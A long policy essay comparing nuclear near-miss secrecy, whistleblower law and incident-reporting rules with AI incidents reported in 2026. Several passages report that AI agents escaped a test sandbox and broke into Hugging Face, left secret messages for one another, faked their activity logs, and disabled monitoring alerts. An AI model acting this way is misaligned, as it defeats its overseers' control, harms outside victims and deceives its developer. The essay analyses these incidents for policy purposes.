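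Officials who report a danger without going public have better protections. A 1988 law bars commanders from punishing members of the armed forces who take a complaint to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or a member of Congress. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most civilian federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law, but they must take classified information to an authorised recipient such as an inspector general.

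Whistleblower laws have gaps. Peurifoy could not have relied on the 1989 act, because Sandia's staff worked for a contractor rather than the government. Government employees whose normal job includes reporting problems can also face a higher burden of proof when they claim retaliation, according to a statement on Capitol Releases about Senator Chuck Grassley's bill to lower it.

These channels are also designed to get a problem to someone who can fix it, and the public may learn nothing. An inspector general can investigate a mishandled warhead and classify the report. A confidential complaint could not have informed the public about Minot, which may be why the officers involved went to a newspaper.

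British law gave McNeilly even less protection. Its official secrets legislation has no public interest defence, and the country's main whistleblowing law does not cover the armed forces. He was lucky that the navy discharged him instead of putting him on trial.

### What a company insider risks

An AI company employee who describes an incident to a journalist is unlikely to go to prison, but risks dismissal, a lawsuit for breach of contract and, as Daniel Kokotajlo's exit from OpenAI showed, the loss of equity worth more than many people earn in a decade. The threat of losing that much may keep people quiet almost as effectively as a criminal law, though it doesn't apply to employees who own little equity or have already sold it.

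The Defend Trade Secrets Act shields people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. But most protections for private-sector workers apply only to particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current law would protect an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach and warned a government body. Among the states, they single out New York as an exception to the rule that the employee must be reporting a legal violation.

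Three newer measures cover AI more directly:

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Pending in the US Senate |
| Who qualifies | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Staff, former staff, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees, and contractors |
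| What they may report | A danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the AI law itself | Breaches of EU law | AI security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities or managers | The company or public authorities; in some cases the public | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer |

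SB 53 is the first of these that an employee of a large American AI company could use, and it is narrower than its supporters had hoped. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The final wording protects people whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who happens to find a log showing an agent inside someone else's network might not qualify, and neither would a tester at an outside firm. In the Gemini case, the first people known to have noticed the break-ins worked for such a firm.

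The danger must also be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing that AI companies have disclosed comes near that. An employee could argue that a smaller incident was a warning of something catastrophic, since the law also covers future risks, but they would risk losing their job if a court disagreed. Employees outside SB 53 still have California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected violations, so "illusion" is a little strong. But that law doesn't help someone who has seen something dangerous but legal.

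The European directive protects many more people than SB 53, including the contractors SB 53 leaves out. It can also protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities do not act or the danger is imminent. Once a whistleblower shows that they suffered harm after reporting, the employer must prove that it had another reason. But the directive only covers breaches of EU law, and a near-miss may not be one. It is also uncertain how far the directive would help an employee in San Francisco who reports to Brussels. Member states may keep their rules on classified information, so it would do little for a European in McNeilly's position.

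### The federal bill

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) with senators from both parties on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to its health and labor committee. The bill would protect people who report what they reasonably believe is a danger, even if they can't show that a company broke the law. It would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. An employee who won a case could get their job back and double their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Double the lost pay might still be much less than the equity a long-serving employee could lose, and the bill offers no rewards like those the Securities and Exchange Commission pays to people who report financial fraud.

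The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in favour of the bill, and that Grassley says companies' alleged use of restrictive agreements discourages employees from coming forward. The bill had not passed by early November 2026. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and that it remained pending afterwards. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

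In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes eventually. The House passed its own version in July, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 for reasons unrelated to AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House's text with one that had only passed a Senate committee.

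A separate House draft would combine whistleblower protections with a three-year override of state laws on AI model development, which many states dislike, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The White House has also opposed state efforts directly, calling a Utah bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue "unfixable" in a letter. The bill then died in the state senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The White House objected to the bill as a whole, which also required safety plans and incident reports, so the letter doesn't prove that the administration objects to protecting whistleblowers.

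### Do victims and rivals make AI incidents harder to hide?

When an AI agent gets into someone else's computers, at least two organisations have a record of it, and the company responsible controls only its own. This ought to make such incidents harder to hide than the mishandling of a bomb on a military base, which may leave no record outside the base. In July 2026 it did, because Hugging Face could publish its account of the incident without asking OpenAI.

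Most victims, though, have not noticed. Of the four AI incidents with fairly complete public dates, only the Hugging Face break-in came to light through its victim. The Australian health department, the Philadelphia police and the US State Department all learned from the company responsible. Google says it made sure its model's three victims knew, which suggests they had not found out on their own. Other victims notice but say nothing. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public learned from Reuters that OpenAI's agent had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology company.

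Nuclear accidents can have outside witnesses too. Villagers at Palomares saw burning aircraft fall from the sky, and farmers near Goldsboro had a bomb in their field. A crashed bomber is much easier to recognise than an odd login or a page of strange posts. But those witnesses could not see how close the bomb had come to exploding. People harmed by an AI company's agent are in a similar position, because the evidence of what the agent was trying to do is in the company's records.

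Rivals help expose hidden incidents more than victims do, by admitting their own rather than informing on each other. OpenAI's admission in July led Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic published what it found around the time Irregular told Google about Gemini. The timing suggests that one client's disclosure may have prompted Irregular to recheck its testing for other clients, though Irregular has not confirmed this. Once three companies had admitted incidents, it was harder for Google to stay silent and less embarrassing to speak up. Nuclear powers rarely felt this pressure, because an admission by one side gave the other something to use against it.

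The missiles from Minot never left the Air Force's possession, so there was no victim to complain and no rival to pressure the service into disclosing the incident. The story still came out in six days because a few officers decided that people should know. The public likewise depends on employees to reveal AI incidents that stay inside a company.

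## Which incidents must be reported, and to whom?

Staff take personal risks when they choose to reveal an incident, and a legal duty to report would spare them that choice. Such duties apply to nuclear weapons, nuclear power stations and AI models, but they differ widely in what must be reported, how quickly and to whom. A US commander must report a burning nuclear bomb within minutes, but only to other officials. A reactor operator must call a regulator, which then publishes the notice. AI companies must report their worst incidents to several governments, but the laws define these so narrowly that OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face breach to any American authority.

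### Bombs and power stations

A US unit that has a Broken Arrow must telephone the Pentagon's command centre within minutes and send a written message soon afterwards. Senior commanders need to know at once, partly so that nobody mistakes an accidental explosion for an attack. The Energy Department is also told, because its specialists help to make the weapon safe. Outsiders are told mainly if they are at risk. Under the Pentagon's 1993 directive, commanders must notify local authorities when a weapon may endanger the public, but that duty does not require anyone to explain afterwards how close a bomb came to exploding.

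Companies that run American nuclear power reactors must report incidents to an outside body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They must phone its operations centre within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event. An operator that declares an emergency has an hour at most. Events with an eight-hour deadline include any condition that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of important equipment. This rule covers near-misses, since an operator may have to report a broken emergency pump even if nobody needed it that day.

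The NRC usually posts the notice on its website by the next working day. For most of these events, the operator then has 60 days to send a written report on the cause, the safety consequences, the planned corrections and any similar events at the same plant. If the operator finds on closer study that an event did not qualify, it can retract the notice.

The NRC tightened its notification rules in 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania showed the need for faster reporting. The reactor lost cooling at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, and the plant did not reach the NRC's regional office until nearly four hours later.

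The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is an example of how the reactor rules work after a close call. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the cooling water. Nobody was harmed, and the public knew within days. But the reporting rules had not helped anyone find the hole. The company had given the NRC misleading information to postpone an inspection, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

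The American public learned about the hole at Davis-Besse within days but about the switches at Goldsboro only after decades, although both were nuclear near-misses, because the Goldsboro bombs belonged to the military. But Chernobyl was a civilian power station, and Moscow said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April 1986, more than two days after the explosion and after a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. A civilian industry is open only if someone independent of the operator can demand a report and publish it. AI companies are civilian too, but no regulator with the NRC's powers oversees them.

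### What nuclear states promised each other

Governments have also agreed to report nuclear accidents to each other. In the 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. The same applied if their warning systems detected unidentified objects. Each side also agreed to announce planned missile launches that would cross its borders in the other's direction.

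The agreement gave no rights to the public or to third countries such as Spain, where American bombs had fallen five years earlier. It also left each government to judge whether a risk of war existed. In November 1979, training data in NORAD's live system made its screens show a large Soviet attack. Moscow learned of the false alarm from the press, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter to complain. The Soviet Union told Washington nothing about Petrov's alarm four years later. A lawyer for either side could have argued that the agreement didn't apply, since there were no objects to report and officers had dismissed each warning within minutes.

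Chernobyl led to a broader treaty, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in September 1986. A country that has an accident must notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, any state that a significant release of radioactive material may reach. Countries may choose whether to report weapon accidents, although the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would. The convention also leaves out near-misses such as the one at Davis-Besse, because the duty depends on a release that crosses a border or may cross one.

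### The AI laws

Four laws now oblige AI companies to report incidents. Three American states have passed nearly matching ones, and the EU has its own.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the EU's code of practice |
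| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, whichever authority is appropriate | State authorities | State authorities | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Enacted; independent audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

The California law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A company that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. The law encourages companies to report incidents involving their smaller models but doesn't require it. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a small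 model, so reporting it may have been optional.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Hugging Face could have used it in July to report the attack. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from anyone else. The law exempts all of these reports from the state's public records act.

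Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, which could reveal trouble earlier. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another "reasonable schedule" by writing to the office.

LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that none of the three state laws specifies what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the company must keep. This is a serious omission. States could ask for much more, as the NRC does when it requires a reactor operator to explain why something went wrong and whether it has happened before. A company reporting to California can stop after stating that an agent broke out and giving the date.

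New York's 72-hour deadline is also less strict than it looks. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law, her office described the deadline as 72 hours from "determining that an incident occurred", so the 72 hours may not have begun for an event that a company is still investigating.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

All three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. An event qualifies if it fits any of these descriptions:

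- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model (the numbers that make up the trained system), resulting in death or bodily injury
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

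The Hugging Face breach does not fit the descriptions that cover model weights and loss of control, because nobody died or was injured. It is odd that the breach does not count as a loss of control. OpenAI's agents left a sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, so most people would say that OpenAI had lost control of them. The law also leaves out the theft of a frontier model if the thief has not yet hurt anyone with it.

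The threshold for harm from a catastrophic risk is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which also limits SB 53's whistleblower protections. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, a fall in share value does not count as damage. No public estimate of Hugging Face's losses comes close to $1 billion.

That leaves deception, and the breach would have to meet every element of it. The agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get round its controls or monitoring. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable, because the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nothing public then showed that they had tried to hide it. Better evidence came on 26 August, when METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. According to METR's report, as described by Mission Local, the agents had left secret messages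 for one another. They had also faked parts of their activity logs, which is difficult to call anything but deceptive.

The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. The breach probably satisfies this element, because the test OpenAI was running at the time measured how well agents could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI or break into a real company.

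The remaining element, that the event shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach satisfies it, because the harm was limited and a long chain of events separates the breach from mass casualties. They also argue that greater hacking ability can't be enough by itself, because most improvements in AI models increase the possible consequences of what an agent does. But the law requires only that an event show an increased risk, which a harmless event can do. About 700 agents took part in an attack that no human had requested, and some of them covered their tracks. An official could reasonably take that as evidence of what a more capable model might do to a hospital or a power grid.

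At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency services office, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither said which required element was missing, though catastrophic risk is the most likely. The state's decision was defensible given what was known then. But Snow spoke sixteen days before METR and Redwood published the evidence about the logs, so the state judged whether the agents were deceptive before outsiders could see the extent of the deception.

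A later episode may fit the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This didn't happen in a test of deception, and the controls the agents disabled were OpenAI's own. Whether it shows increased catastrophic risk is again a matter of opinion. Since reports to the state are confidential, outsiders don't know whether OpenAI filed one. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

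### Knowing before reporting

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the definition requires investigation before reporting. Someone has to investigate an event to decide whether it involved deception or revealed a greater risk, but governments want reports so that they can find out such things.

The wording makes the problem worse. A company has to explain why an incident qualifies, which in effect means arguing the case against itself. The 15 days run from when it discovers a "critical safety incident", so a company that has found something strange but not yet decided whether it was critical could say that the period has not begun. The NRC avoided much of this by asking operators to call first and letting them retract the report later.

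The California legislature may not have had an event like the Hugging Face breach in mind when it passed SB 53. One of its findings, in the text reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is that incident reporting helps to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI. The breach happened in a company's own test, and one of the models involved had not been released. Still, reports under the law must state whether an incident involved internal use, so the legislature had not entirely overlooked what happens before release.

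Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, blames Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047, which he told Mission Local he believed would have covered the breach. He is probably right, because SB 1047 would have made companies report a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, or a critical failure of their controls, even if nobody was hurt. But like SB 53, it required that the event "demonstrably" increase the risk of enormous harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and has since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

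Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* says that companies need not report the specifics of a risk until harm has occurred, which leaves the burden on whistleblowers. This is slightly overstated, because the law's deception category does not require harm. But the only AI incident that a California official has publicly assessed under the law did not meet its criteria.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the breach, alleging that it created a public nuisance and violated the state's unfair competition law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". He wants a court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the alleged practices. OpenAI replied that it has been open about the episode and that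 the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The lawsuit may eventually produce more information than a report to the state would have, but it began four months after the breach, whereas SB 53 would have required a report by 4 August.

### The European rules

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold for reporting than the state laws. It presumes that a model is risky enough to require incident reporting if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The provider must report serious incidents, including those that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property. It must also report possible corrective measures, which the American laws do not require.

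The Act does not define "without undue delay", but the EU's voluntary code of practice does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta refused. Companies that follow it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so if the five-day limit applied, its report was due by 25 July.

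The EU AI Office has been looking into OpenAI's notification of the breach. It is debatable whether the Act required OpenAI to report it. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market, and one of the two models involved was unreleased. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, which weakens that defence. OpenAI could also argue that a break-in that injured nobody was not "serious", although the code expressly mentions cyberattacks. If the Office finds that OpenAI was late, punishing it may be difficult, because the European Commission could not fine providers of these models until 2 August 2026, after the five-day reporting deadline had passed.

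Arnold and Llerena note that the Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, American officials could learn about an American company's incident from Europe sooner than from California.

### The White House demand

On 10 October 2026, a day after the news about Anthropic's police tip and visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving runaway agents to the federal government immediately. Its leaders, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and three other officials, warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, from the Turkish state broadcaster, described this as replacing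 voluntary notification with compulsory accountability.

The task force's October demand that AI companies report incidents cannot create a legal duty by itself, because that takes a statute giving the government the power. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying the Anadolu Agency's account of an Axios report, says the task force called reporting a national security duty and not a voluntary step, but the article describes no way of monitoring compliance and no penalty. In 2023, President Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act requiring companies to report on training and safety tests of their most powerful models, but Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in 2025. Nobody has publicly identified the law behind the October demand.

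Companies may obey a government demand even if the official making it cannot fine them. They sell to the government and want its goodwill, and the official can still make their lives difficult. But if the demand doesn't define a reportable incident, companies decide what counts, and the easiest way to comply is to report little.

The Force first met formally on 15 October and adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Defence undersecretary Emil Michael, one of the Force's leaders, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The system could become the reporting channel that the October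 statement lacked.

The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices, so within a week the government had described reporting as both mandatory and voluntary. The practices include preserving model weights and test environments as far as necessary for an investigation, according to The Vanguard USA. This is useful, and the state laws don't include it.

Existing federal reporting law is a poor substitute. A 2022 statute directs CISA to make critical infrastructure companies report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, but the duty to report falls on the company that was attacked. Securities law is narrower still, requiring listed companies to tell investors about material cyber incidents. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would make AI companies report incidents, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier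 AI Safety Requirements*.

### Proposals to widen the duty

California may change its definition first. On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations from state agencies and four outside experts, summarised in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include state safety standards, compulsory independent testing and a power to order a dangerous model shut down. Wiblin, who supports the plan and wants it to go further, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the definition would widen to cover any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

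Under that rule, OpenAI would clearly have had to report the Hugging Face breach, and its deadline would have been 22 July. If the rule covered a model as small as Haiku 4.5, Anthropic would have had to report the Philadelphia tip by 30 September, a week before it called the police. The rule would not have helped Anthropic notice the tip sooner.

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting requirements on how much a report is likely to teach the government. Companies would report unexpected behaviour, advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures. An agency could revise the list as some events become well understood, and investigate when a short report is not enough. Arnold and Llerena also want states to share what they learn. Some state laws restrict this, so Illinois could receive a warning about an unreleased model without federal officials learning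 of it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), by a working group at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, is more cautious. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in bad rules and one that waits may leave people exposed. The paper presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, by letting companies design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims, and concludes that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The group included two researchers from GovAI, which studies AI policy, and one contributor has since joined the California office that receives the reports. In the group's view, how that office sorts the reports is one of the early choices that will shape the system for years.

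*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by AEI, a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, also supports compulsory transparency, on the ground that detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. This is a reason to expand reporting before pursuing the more ambitious parts of California's plan. A reporting duty doesn't tell a company how to build a model, and it would supply the evidence that people who disagree about the other measures say they want.

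#### Near-misses and safe harbours

An unreported near-miss can leave others to repeat the same mistake, as happened in aviation in 1974. That autumn, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an ambiguous clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

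The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking pilots to report close calls, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. The FAA also agreed not to fine or suspend pilots for most accidental violations they report within ten days. This protection, known as a safe harbour, does not cover crimes or accidents.

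*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine safety-critical industries and finds that systems run by regulators work differently from those run by other agencies. It identifies seven basic choices in designing a system, including how far a risk must have materialised before it is reported. The state AI laws cover severe events and offer no separate channel for milder ones. The simplest model would be compulsory reporting of serious incidents to a regulator and protected, voluntary reporting of near-misses to another body. NIST asks for voluntary near-miss reports but promises no protection in return.

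A safe harbour would be harder to design for AI than for pilots. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Removing the company's name from a report about agents taking over a German wiki would not have hidden its identity for long. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, which would help with routine events but remove most of the useful detail from reports of unusual ones. The protection would also go to a company rather than an individual, and the company might treat prompt filing as an easy way to avoid penalties for carelessness. One answer is to bar prosecutors from using the report as evidence but leave the company liable for any damage.

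#### Too many reports, or too little looking

A broad reporting duty for AI companies could produce more reports than the receiving agency can handle. American banks must report suspicious transactions and risk penalties if they miss one, so they file more than four million reports a year, and investigators never act on most of them. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every attempt to cheat on a test counts as a loss of control, a large company might have to file thousands of reports every week.

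Much of this is avoidable. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies send periodic reports for most events and rapid notice only for the few that need an urgent response. They add that the category of reportable events can be wide as long as the report is short, as it is under current state laws. The definition still has to exclude trivial events, and "any loss of control" is too loose to do that without a list of examples or a test of seriousness, such as whether an agent reached systems outside the company.

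The effect on candour is harder to fix. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company can avoid having to report old incidents by not searching its logs. A short deadline strengthens the incentive not to search, because it leaves less time to find out whether an alarming log entry is significant. Anthropic's searches in 2026 uncovered the police tip and the visa applications, and led to a warning from the White House and a week of bad press.

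Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in risk assessments, which companies might skip or do carelessly if a finding triggers a report. They propose a minimum standard for the assessment. The equivalent for incidents would be a duty to monitor agents and review logs at set intervals, so that a careless company could not avoid reporting incidents by failing to notice them. California's plan would move in this direction by giving independent evaluators full access to the company's people and information, and giving the state their unredacted findings.

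None of this is law yet. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has named incident reporting among the parts he supports, according to Wiblin. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of both houses vote to make it take effect immediately or the governor calls a special session. By then New York's 72-hour rule will have been in force for a year. It uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, which the Hugging Face breach did not meet.

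## Can outsiders obtain the records?

Reporting laws put an account of an incident into a government file, but separate laws usually determine whether the public can read it. In the United States, anyone can request the government's records of a nuclear weapons accident and may get them after several years and an appeal or two, but the public has no such right to request records from an AI company.

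### How to ask for a secret document

Anyone, including foreigners, may make a FOIA request without giving a reason. The requester writes to the agency that holds the record and describes it well enough for staff to find it. The agency has 20 working days to decide, and can take 10 more in "unusual circumstances". If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court. If it misses the deadline, the requester can sue immediately.

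The Freedom of Information Act lists nine exemptions, and two of them cover most nuclear secrets. Exemption 1 protects information that an agency has properly classified. Exemption 3 protects whatever another statute requires the agency to withhold, such as Restricted Data. If the agency can reasonably black out the protected passages, it must release the rest.

In 1971 Patsy Mink and 32 other members of Congress sued for papers about a planned underground nuclear test in Alaska. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not look at the classified ones to check whether they had been classified properly. Congress changed the law in 1974, over President Gerald Ford's veto, so a judge may now read a disputed document in private. Judges still rarely overrule an agency, because they tend to accept its officials' predictions of the damage that releasing a document would cause.

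An agency can also refuse to say whether a record exists. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the Glomar Explorer, the ship the CIA used to raise part of the Soviet submarine K-129. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep that story out of the press, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

Someone who wants a particular classified document can instead request a mandatory declassification review under the executive order on classification. The agency must then review the document and release whatever no longer needs protection.

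| | FOIA request | Mandatory declassification review |
|---|---|---|
| What to ask for | Any records on a subject, if staff can find them | A specific classified document |
| Time allowed | 20 to 30 working days | One year |
| Last appeal | Federal court | Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel |
| Restricted Data | Exempt | Outside the panel's authority |

The panel's members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the office of the director of national intelligence and the president's national security staff. The CIA can add a voting member when its own information is in dispute. Because the panel decides by majority, a single agency can't block a release, although its head can appeal to the president. The panel has released more than the agency was willing to in most of the cases it has decided. A requester who loses before the panel cannot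 go to court.

### Eleven years for one report

The best-known nuclear near-miss document to come out this way is a 1990 review of Able Archer 83, the NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet commanders. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, wrote it after more than 75 interviews and with access to all the American files. The journalist Don Oberdorfer disclosed the report's existence in a 1991 book, which helped a great deal because requesters could then ask for it by name.

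The National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington that collects declassified documents, first requested the report in 2004. According to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), the George H. W. Bush presidential library tried to get the report released, but an unnamed agency would not let the library carry out a review and had not finished its own. The appeals panel helped break the deadlock, and the Archive published the report in October 2015. The Archive calls this a 12-year fight, although eleven years had passed since the 2004 request.

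The board had concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". During the exercise, Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would fire them, and suspended all flights except intelligence missions for a week. American officers in Europe saw signs of an unusual alert and did nothing. The board thought this was the right decision, but that the officers had made it on instinct because nobody had told them what such signs might mean. It also found that President Reagan had received assessments that "understated the risks".

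Secrecy also misled America's allies. In 1984 the State Department asked for a version of the official intelligence estimate that it could share with NATO governments. The version the allies received left out Able Archer and the Soviet reaction to it, though their own forces had taken part in the exercise.

Jones and colleagues call the review the strongest evidence yet that the danger was real. It probably is, because no other study drew on all the American files. But nearly all the information from intercepted communications, which would show how far Soviet preparations went, is still blacked out. A CIA study that the Archive also obtained reached no conclusion about how much of the war scare reflected real fear of an imminent nuclear war.

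Under the 25-year rule, a report from 1990 was due for automatic declassification at the end of 2015, so the panel's decision nominally brought its release forward by about ten weeks. But the due date does not guarantee release. Another document about the same exercise was due a year earlier, and the CIA is still withholding its copy.

### The memorandum that went back into the dark

The board said it would probably never have studied the war scare without Leonard Perroots, the air force general who had decided not to respond to the Soviet alert in 1983. In January 1989, as he retired as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Perroots sent a memorandum around the government. He wrote that American intercepts had shown a Soviet air army preparing for the "immediate use of nuclear weapons", and asked what might have happened if the United States had raised its own alert in response.

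In 2017 the DIA could not find its former director's letter, according to Unredacted (2017), the National Security Archive's blog. The Archive filed another request the following year. Six months later the DIA called the request "unusual" and placed it 1,133rd in the queue, and the Archive sued (National Security Archive, 2019).

The State Department's historians then published the text in February 2021, while the lawsuit was still pending, in an official volume of documents on relations with the Soviet Union. In *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"*, the National Security Archive (2021) credited the historians with declassifying it.

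The National Security Archive also asked the CIA for a copy of the original, but the CIA refused. Judge James Boasberg ruled in the CIA's favour because it "was not properly involved in the document's disclosure", and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2024. The reasoning is that one agency cannot waive another's right to secrecy by publishing its secrets. That rule is sensible for a leak or a clerical mistake, but odd for an official history that thanked the CIA for full access to its records. The Archive posted the public text beside the CIA's censored copy, so readers could see which published sentences the government was still defending as secret.

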